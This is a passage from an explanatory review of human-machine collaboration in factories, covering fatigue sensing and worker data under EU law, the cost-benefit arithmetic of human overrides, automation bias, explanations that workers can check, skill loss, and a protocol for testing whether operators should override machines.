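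In *Fairness in Designing Decision-Making Processes With Multi-Agent Systems and Human Factors*, Vieira, Zeiner and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that assigns workers to lines in a car-parts plant, partly based on sensor data. The survey also describes RT-PROFASY, a platform for monitoring workers, and CEPC, a controller that adjusts production.

| System | Data about the worker | What it changes | What the full loop would add |
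|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that follows muscle fatigue | Live muscle signals | Its own share of the effort | Decisions beyond one robot |
| Vieira and colleagues' prototype | Strain over past weeks, stated preferences | Which line a worker joins | Live data, and feedback on the results |
| Mohapatra and colleagues' display | Live fatigue estimate | Nothing by itself | A link to the schedule |
| RT-PROFASY | Body and production data | Nothing by itself; managers analyse the data later | A change during the shift, and the worker's reply |
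| CEPC | None | The workflow, which a person can override | Any data about the worker |

The survey gives three causes for the gap. Sensing specialists work in biomedical engineering and computer vision, scheduling specialists work in industrial engineering, and the two groups rarely talk. Scheduling programs need a fixed number, such as 12 minutes per part, but sensors produce noisy estimates that differ from person to person. A proper test requires a real factory, instruments from several fields and many willing workers.

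The finding of "no system" applies only to public evidence. The researchers searched five databases for peer-reviewed papers in English published from 2018 to 2026. A paper had to match terms for all four themes, so the search could have missed work described in other words. They also left out proprietary systems and unpublished company reports, and a manufacturer that had built such a loop might have good reasons not to advertise it. The finding still matters to buyers, because a supplier who offers the whole loop can hardly point to an independent test of it.

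The survey's claim that physical monitoring is mature is less convincing. It is based partly on the 43-person study, which was less realistic than the survey suggests. If the sensing is also weaker than the survey suggests, a plant that connected it to the schedule today would mostly be changing the schedule in response to sensing errors.

### How adaptation can cost a worker control

A tired worker can often slow down a little, swap with a colleague or speak to the team leader. An adaptive system may make the change for her based on an estimate she disputes, and she then has to argue against a number that looks like a measurement. In the Northwestern study, though, the number was only a prediction of what the person would say if asked. If she honestly says 4 and the software shows 7, the prediction is wrong.

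People can misjudge their own drowsiness, and a drowsy crane driver endangers others, so a plant may want a limit that applies whatever the driver says. It should agree on the limit with the workers beforehand and keep it to the few tasks where a lapse could hurt somebody.

Managers can also use the data later for purposes it was not collected for. RT-PROFASY combines body data with production data for managers to analyse afterwards. A manager who sees that one worker's fatigue rises earlier than her colleagues' may remember it when her contract comes up for renewal. A plant can reduce this risk by keeping raw readings on a device that the worker controls, showing supervisors only the agreed change, and deleting the estimates when the shift ends.

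Adaptation can also become a way to speed people up. *Human-centered industry 5.0 technologies for occupational risk reduction* describes a trial in which personalised workload management cut the average task time from 11.91 to 9.46 seconds, about a fifth, while the average heart rate rose from 78.5 to 82.1 beats a minute. The rise is small and may be harmless, but a worker could fairly ask who gained from the personalisation. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, another review, argues that plants should not use body data solely to raise output, and that each change should bring an explicit benefit such as less strain or more safety.

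### Inferring and asking

A worker can rate her fatigue in a few seconds, so asking her is the obvious alternative to measuring it with equipment, though the two methods fail in different ways.

| | Inferring from sensors | Asking the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Works best for | Slow strain she doesn't notice, or moments when her hands and attention are busy | Pain, a bad night, what she would rather do, why she paused |
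| Typical error | Confuses hurry, heat or effort with fatigue | She gives a safe answer because her boss may see it |
| Cost | Equipment, calibration for each person, sensitive data | Interruptions |

Asking a worker about her state works only if an honest answer cannot hurt her. Sensors don't solve this problem, because they collect the information even when she still has reason to withhold it.

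Vieira and colleagues use both methods. Each worker rates their preference for each of three production lines from 0 to 1. As in Nasuta and colleagues' planner, sensors also supply a "resilience" score that falls with strain. Here the score runs from 0 to 1, is based on heart rate, skin temperature and heat flow, and is averaged over the last 20 working days. The system uses both scores to negotiate who works on which line.

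The weights given to resilience and preference can determine which worker is assigned to a line. Suppose worker A has a resilience score of 0.9 and a preference score of 0.2 for the heaviest line, while worker B scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the two scores count equally, B's stronger preference gets him the line, with a weighted average of 0.60 to A's 0.55. If resilience counts twice as much as preference, A gets it by 0.67 to 0.53, despite her low preference for it.

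A 20-day average also reacts slowly. If every day counts the same, a worker who usually scores 0.9 and has one terrible day at 0.3 drops only to 0.87. The score can help spread strain over a month, but it cannot show that her shoulder hurts this morning, so she needs a quick way to report it. Vieira and colleagues leave further channels for workers' and managers' feedback to future work. They cite a 2020 study of shift scheduling in which people's sense of fairness came from the reasons colleagues gave each other when they negotiated, and a score gives no such reasons.

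A sensible compromise is for the system to offer the robot's help when sensors suggest a worker needs it, and to change nothing unless she accepts. Even a mediocre estimate of her state is then useful, because she can dismiss a false alarm with one tap on a screen. The same estimate would be far less useful if each false alarm took away her task.

### European rules on workers' data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. Heart readings used to estimate fatigue will usually count as health data. The exceptions include explicit consent, occupational medicine and duties under employment law. Consent is a weak basis at work, because an employee may not feel free to refuse. The GDPR gives biometric data the same protection only when the data is used to identify a person.

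The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, which widens its ban on AI that infers workers' emotions from such data. According to the 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, heartbeats, EEG and body movements can all be biometric data, and factories count as workplaces. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

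Medical and safety uses are exempt. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis of the ban, explains how narrow the exemption is. Safety means protecting life and health, the employer must show an explicit need, and nobody may reuse the data for another purpose. For a designer, the line runs roughly like this:

| What the software infers | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
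| Fatigue or pain | Outside, because these are physical states and not emotions |
| Where a worker is looking | Outside, as long as the software infers no emotion from it |
| Stress, as part of a general well-being programme | The exemption does not cover it |
| Interest or attention | Unclear at work; the guidelines prohibit emotion recognition that infers students' interest and attention |
| Whether a worker is unhappy or angry | Prohibited |

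The EU AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work, but it does not count physical states such as fatigue as emotions. It lists mental load in neither category, so a company needs legal advice before buying a system that estimates mental load from body signals. A camera that measures hesitation may be lawful, but adding a score for anxiety could make it unlawful.

Software that the ban does not cover can still be high-risk. Assigning work based on an estimate of a worker's fatigue would probably count as allocating tasks by personal traits, so the high-risk rules, including Article 14 on human oversight, would apply from December 2027. The employer must then inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system. A 2002 directive also requires larger employers to consult employees' representatives on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised.

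Informing and consulting workers still leaves the decision with the employer. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that workers gain no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed, and that collective bargaining should cover both its design and its introduction. They add that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. They also point to an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains.

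The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* that leaked drafts would ban employers from using AI on workers' brain data, with exceptions for fatigue and safety monitoring. Fatigue and safety are the usual reasons for putting an EEG headset on a factory worker, so the exceptions may matter more in manufacturing than the ban.

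## Reviewing and overriding machine decisions

An **override** is a person's decision to replace what a machine proposed or did, such as when a worker dismisses a false fatigue alarm, a planner changes a schedule, or an inspector rejects a defect warning. Companies usually allow overrides so that people can catch the machine's mistakes. But people also reverse some correct decisions, so the value of their overrides depends on how often they correct mistakes, how often they introduce them, and the consequences of each.

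### The arithmetic of an override

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and 80 of them are wrong. The operator overrides 100 decisions, correcting 30 errors but replacing 70 correct decisions with wrong ones. Errors rise from 80 to 80 − 30 + 70 = 120.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, 80 of them wrong, and a reviewer overrides 100, including 30 of the wrong ones. That takes some skill, since 100 decisions picked at random would include only about 8 errors. But 920 of the machine's decisions were good, so overriding even 1 in 13 of those produces 70 needless overrides.

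Counting errors treats them all as equally expensive, which they rarely are. Let *N* be the cost of a needless override, *M* the cost of a missed error and *s* the share of overrides that are justified. An average override saves *s* × *M* and costs (1 − *s*) × *N*, so overriding pays when

*s* > *N* / (*N* + *M*)

If a needless override and a missed error do equal harm, 50% of overrides must be correct to break even, and the operator's 30% is too low. If a missed error does nine times as much harm, the break-even share is 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. Her 30 repairs then prevent 270 units of harm and her 70 needless overrides cause 70, for a net gain of 200. A weld inspector can therefore accept many false alarms if each one only requires a second look and a missed crack could injure somebody. A planner who moves jobs around can accept fewer needless overrides, because a wrong move can do as much harm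 as leaving a bad plan alone.

The average can hide a bad habit. Suppose the operator also notes why she overrides.

| Reason for the override | Overrides | Errors repaired | Good decisions spoiled | Net gain if a missed error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knew something the machine had no data on | 40 | 28 | 12 | +240 |
| The proposal looked odd | 60 | 2 | 58 | −40 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 | +200 |

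She would do better to let the odd-looking proposals through, but nobody could find that out from the total.

The result also changes when the machine improves. Suppose an update cuts the machine's errors from 80 to 20, and the operator still catches 37.5% of the errors and overrides 7.6% of the good decisions. She now repairs 7 or 8 errors and spoils about 75 good decisions. Her judgement is as good as before, but only 9% of her overrides are justified, so they do more harm than good even if repairing an error matters nine times as much as spoiling a good decision. A plant should therefore redo this calculation after every major update.

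The formula leaves out the reviewer's time, which limits how many proposals she can check properly. It also leaves out accountability and a worker's right to a say. A plant that keeps the override for those reasons can use the formula to calculate what it loses by doing so.

### Do people and machines do better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments comparing a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) higher than the person alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

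The gap depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination was 0.54 worse than the AI. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same interface for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
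| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the advice. If so, a final human check helps least on the tasks that machines do best, and it may help less as machines improve.

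The participants included doctors, students and people hired online, and the AI systems are mostly several generations old. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By late October the agents had included 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

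Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, since the experiments differed in many other ways, but it fits the Lam Research game, in which the engineer found the promising region and the algorithm did the fine-tuning. The easiest arrangement to build is one where the person and the machine each make the whole decision and the person chooses between the two answers, but it is also the one that most often fails to use what the machine can do.

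### Overriding the answer or correcting the input

Laboratory tasks seldom account for knowledge that workers have and the software lacks. Field experiments do, but the most informative ones come from shops, warehouses and customer service rather than factories.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, ran an experiment with a car parts retailer. Its software recommended which products to remove from which stores, and its merchants could overrule the software and keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. Merchants' knowledge probably adds most for new products,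 which have little sales history.

In a later experiment with 24 merchants and 17,476 products at a spare-parts chain, merchants could change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that these adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software.

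The two experiments concerned different decisions, so they don't prove that correcting an input works better than overriding an answer, but the explanation is plausible. A merchant may know that a local garage has closed, but she is unlikely to calculate stock levels better than an algorithm does. Changing the input uses what she knows and leaves the calculation to the software. Likewise, a production planner who hears that a delivery will be two days late should enter the new date and let the software reschedule, instead of rearranging the jobs by hand.

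Correcting inputs such as demand forecasts doesn't always help either. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products.

A plant can also change the machine to suit the people who override it. In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells workers which items to put in which box and in what order. Workers depart from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slows packing down. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, argue that workers sometimes do this because they have information the algorithm lacks and find a better solution, and sometimes because the instructions are too awkward to follow exactly or they would rather not follow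 them.

Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when a worker would switch to a larger box than instructed, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Most of the switching continued, so the model predicted only part of it. The method would suit a factory packing station or assembly cell, where repeated overrides often mean that the software doesn't account for some part of the work, such as how hard it is to force a part into a tight space.

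Whether an override is needless also depends on the objective. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, found that craft workers overruled sales forecasts partly because of what they could see and sense on the spot, and partly for reasons that mattered to their craft but were unrelated to economic efficiency. Some of those overrides would count as mistakes if judged only by profit.

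### Stepping in while the machine is working

When an agent carries out a whole task, the person who steps in also has to take over half-finished work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied this problem in customer service on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, over 17 days in August 2024.

A company randomly chose 302 of 647 workers to supervise an agent that answered customers' standard requests, while the others answered all requests themselves. Monitoring software alerted supervisors when it detected trouble, and they could also step in unprompted. Standard chats became 16.8% shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem, but the ratings they gave fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

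The researchers then matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone.

| What happened to the agent's chat | Chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found a request the agent could not handle | 4,879 | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 954 | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
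| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 3,874 | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Supervisors rescued the chats that had failed for technical reasons, though this took extra time. They did badly with frustrated customers, whom the software usually passed to them late in the chat. In those chats they replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the supervisors saw little chance of recovery and so made less effort.

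Timing may not be the whole explanation, because supervisors who stepped in unprompted chose their chats and may have picked the ones they could still save. The agent is also two years old, and a current one would probably fail less often. Late handovers cause trouble in factories too. If an alarm sounds only after the pressure in an extruder has climbed for ten minutes, the operator takes over a barrel that is nearly blocked. A designer can check for late handovers by recording the state of the process at each handover and judging whether the operator still had a good option.

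In the experiment, supervisors' ratings also rose by 0.09 on the chats they still handled themselves, apparently because the agent's help let them switch between customers less often.

### Trusting too much and too little

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms to classify and attached a deliberately wrong AI suggestion to 12 of them. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct classifications fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

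The effect can also be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their judgement to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgement in the other 38, which were about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them give up correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

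Automation bias arises partly because people avoid extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. A factory screen that accepts a proposal with one tap but requires a six-field form to override it therefore encourages some automation bias. Allowing either choice with one tap, with an optional field for a reason, would remove most of the difference in effort.

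The bias can look like a success, as a pilot at a Turkish kitchen-appliance factory illustrates. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that scanned cooker hoods with a camera and showed the operator possible defects. The time per check fell from 82 to 61 seconds, the station needed one operator instead of three, and operators reported significantly less mental demand, but they also looked at the hoods 82% less often.

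Scanning surfaces all day is tiring, so fewer looks are welcome if the software finds the defects. But the number of looks would also fall if operators stopped checking. The detector was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook lit button icons for flaws. An operator can dismiss such an alarm at a glance, but she can't correct a defect the software missed if she no longer looks at the rest of the hood. A plant that copies this cell should therefore also count the defective hoods that get through.

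People can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a system without good reason. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In industry, distrust often leads someone to switch the system off. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) warns that operators used to controlling one quantity at a time may disable software that adjusts several at once, because its actions seem unintuitive. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) makes the stronger claim, based on the judgement of people in the field rather than measurement, that plant operators will turn a system off at the first false output they can't explain.

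Distrust is sometimes justified. The employees who ignored a planning system that updated once a day were often right about the state of the shop. The aim is for people to rely on the machine where it is reliable, so they need to see how its decisions turn out. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) summarises a model in which supervisors may never find this out. For example, an operator who always overrides a certain kind of proposal never learns what would have happened if she had let it through.

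In Qi and Wang's model, mistaken beliefs about the AI matter more as it improves. If people overrate it, they may cut their effort so much that a better AI produces worse results overall, whereas if they underrate it, results still improve but more slowly. This is a mathematical result, not an observation, but it suggests telling operators the machine's actual error rate on their own products. Introducing the machine gradually also helps. Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023), in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, cite research in which people lost trust in a machine when it made mistakes, especially if it acted by itself, while a machine that only gave advice could regain their trust over time.

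### Explanations that a worker can check

An explanation might help people who trust a machine too much or too little because they can't judge its output. The best factory evidence is an experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), run at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. In it, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. All of them saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing where the AI suspected the fault.

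| | AI alone | Worker with score | Worker with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of the shares of good and defective boards judged correctly) | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards found | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong AI verdicts that workers overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct AI verdicts that workers overruled | – | 6.5% | 1.4% |

Based on the accuracy figures, the AI misjudged only 5 of the 200 boards, missing 2 defects and raising 3 false alarms. A worker with only the score corrected about 4 of these errors but wrongly reversed about 13 correct verdicts. Only a quarter of the overrides were justified, and the total rose from 5 errors to about 13. A worker with the heatmap corrected nearly 5 errors and wrongly reversed about 3 correct verdicts, so almost two thirds of the overrides were justified and about 3 errors remained. The heatmap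 helped mainly by reducing how often workers overruled the AI when it was right, since it hardly changed how many of the AI's errors they caught.

The heatmap didn't slow workers down, since both groups took about five seconds per image. But workers with the heatmap did only slightly better than the AI alone. They found almost the same share of defects and raised fewer false alarms. Nobody inspected the boards without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how well the workers would have done alone. About 14% of the boards were defective, far more than on a normal line, which may have kept people alert. Vision software has also improved since 2021, so the AI alone would be harder to beat today.

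Senoner and colleagues repeated the test with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. The heatmap again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the radiologists overruled wrong AI verdicts slightly less often with it (50.8%) than without it (57.7%). A factory worker can check a heatmap on a circuit board by comparing two pictures to see whether a component is missing, whereas a shadow highlighted on a chest X-ray may still be ambiguous. Being able to check the result probably matters more than the heatmap itself, so an explanation for the shop floor should direct the worker to something she can verify in the time she has. For example, "Crack suspected at the lower left corner" gives her a specific place to check, while a list of the model's most important variables usually doesn't.

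The explanation also has to reflect the real reason for the machine's output. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), most published work on industrial inspection shows heatmaps that highlight the right region without testing whether that region drives the prediction. A simple check is to cover the highlighted area and run the model again. If the prediction stays the same, the heatmap doesn't show what drove it.

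Workers' approval of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it works. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a hospital planning tool that gave a short reason for each suggested shift change. Planners liked the reasons, but these had no significant effect on how often planners accepted the advice or how confident they felt. The tool also showed the uncertainty in its forecasts as a band, which many planners misread. The researchers cite earlier work in which people judged an AI's reliability better when they saw it as a frequency, such as "right in 8 of 10 cases like this one".

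Many experiments have produced mixed evidence on explanations. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect. In the generative-AI studies, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though the researchers call that result exploratory.

### The practice that automation takes away

Even a well-informed operator can override the machine only if she still knows how to do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

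Taking over needs more skill than routine control, because it happens when something has gone wrong. But operators keep their skills and learn how the process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and the machine now does that routine work. Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors of an automated plant still have the skills they gained in manual work, which their successors will never acquire. Watching the machine is no substitute for practice, because people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may need the largest investment in training.

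Recent measurements of skill loss come mainly from outside factories. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised experiment, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If the drop is mostly skill loss, the doctors lost that skill within a few months.

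Skills don't all fade at the same rate. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. By analogy, an extruder operator might still know how to turn down the screw speed but no longer notice early that the barrel is about to block.

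Plants can choose among several remedies, none of which has much evidence from manufacturing:

- **Scheduled manual work.** Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift. The cost is often modest. The 40% steam saving at ENEOS Materials means that running the distillation column by hand takes about two thirds more steam. If five crews each ran the column by hand for four hours a month, total steam use would rise by just under 2%.
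- **Drills on a simulator or digital twin.** These allow practice on faults that nobody would cause on purpose in a real plant. They cover only the faults that somebody thought to model, so the Casner study suggests drilling diagnosis as well as the response.
- **Help that leaves the thinking to the person.** Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils an AI system for mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice and 17% worse in a later exam without it, compared with pupils who never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the later loss. The finding concerns beginners who are learning, and nobody knows whether hints also preserve the skill of an expert.
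- **Mixed jobs.** In the Taobao experiment, supervisors continued to handle other chats themselves. Wang and colleagues warn that people who only supervise may lose their skills and their knowledge of customers' problems. Their experiment was too short to measure this.

### A test protocol

A plant can test whether its operators should be able to override a machine by comparing three arrangements on similar work: the person alone, the machine alone, and both together. Before the test, the plant should set the cost of each kind of mistake and choose an independent way to check the judgments, such as X-raying each weld. For example, each arrangement might judge 1,000 welds, with a missed defect costing nine times as much as a needless rejection.

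| Arrangement | Missed defects | Needless rejections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 18 | 30 | 192 |
| Machine alone | 8 | 40 | 112 |
| Both together | 6 | 65 | 119 |

Together, the person and the machine miss the fewest defects but cost slightly more than the machine alone. Adding the person prevents two missed defects but causes 25 more needless rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a missed defect costs more than 12.5 times as much as a needless rejection. Without the middle row, the plant would have seen only a large improvement over the person alone.

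Every operator should work under both arrangements that involve a person, in random order and on different parts, so that one very good inspector doesn't distort the comparison. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) follows this principle in a classroom experiment where each participant plays three rounds of a stock-keeping game, each with a different division of work between the person, an algorithm and a language model. The machine can judge all the parts in the background, so filling in its own row of the table takes little extra work.

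The system should log every override with the machine's proposal, the person's decision and reason, the time they took to decide, and the outcome. It should also record what would have happened without the override, which is harder to determine. For a weld, an X-ray can show whether the machine was right. For a schedule or a machine setting, the plant can carry out the machine's proposal anyway in a random share of disagreements, as the car-parts retailer did in 15% of its stores. It should do this only where a mistake would do little damage and nobody could get hurt. The plant also needs to check a random sample of accepted proposals, because the override log misses errors that nobody caught.

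A plant can test whether operators are still checking by slipping a few known mistakes into the normal stream, such as a photograph of a cracked weld with the verdict "good", and counting how many they catch. Many planted errors would make people unusually watchful, so one or two in a hundred is more realistic than the 12 in 40 of the mammogram experiment. At that rate results accumulate slowly, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If operators catch 24 of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The software must stop every planted error before it affects production, even if the operator approves it. Workers should know that the plant does this, and managers should not use the results against individuals, or people will learn to spot the tests instead of the defects.

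Speed is a misleading measure on its own. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) argues that timing people's work with AI rewards over-trust, since those who check less finish sooner and miss more errors. Tests should therefore count missed errors as well as time. People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment that Qi and Wang cite, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had saved them time, although their work had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that is no reason to trust people's impressions of the time saved.

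The plant should also measure the effect on the workers. Ünal and colleagues used NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on the demands of a task, before and after the robot arrived. The plant should ask about control separately, because a job can become less demanding when the worker has less to decide. It can ask operators whether they still influence the method, the pace and the criteria, and use the log to count how many of their overrides took effect and how many a supervisor or the software reversed.

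A single week of testing mostly measures how operators respond to a new system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers recommendations for experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly. A plant could repeat the comparison after three months, then twice a year, and after each major update of the machine. If the results in the row for the person alone get worse from one test to the next, the operators are losing the skill they would need to take over.
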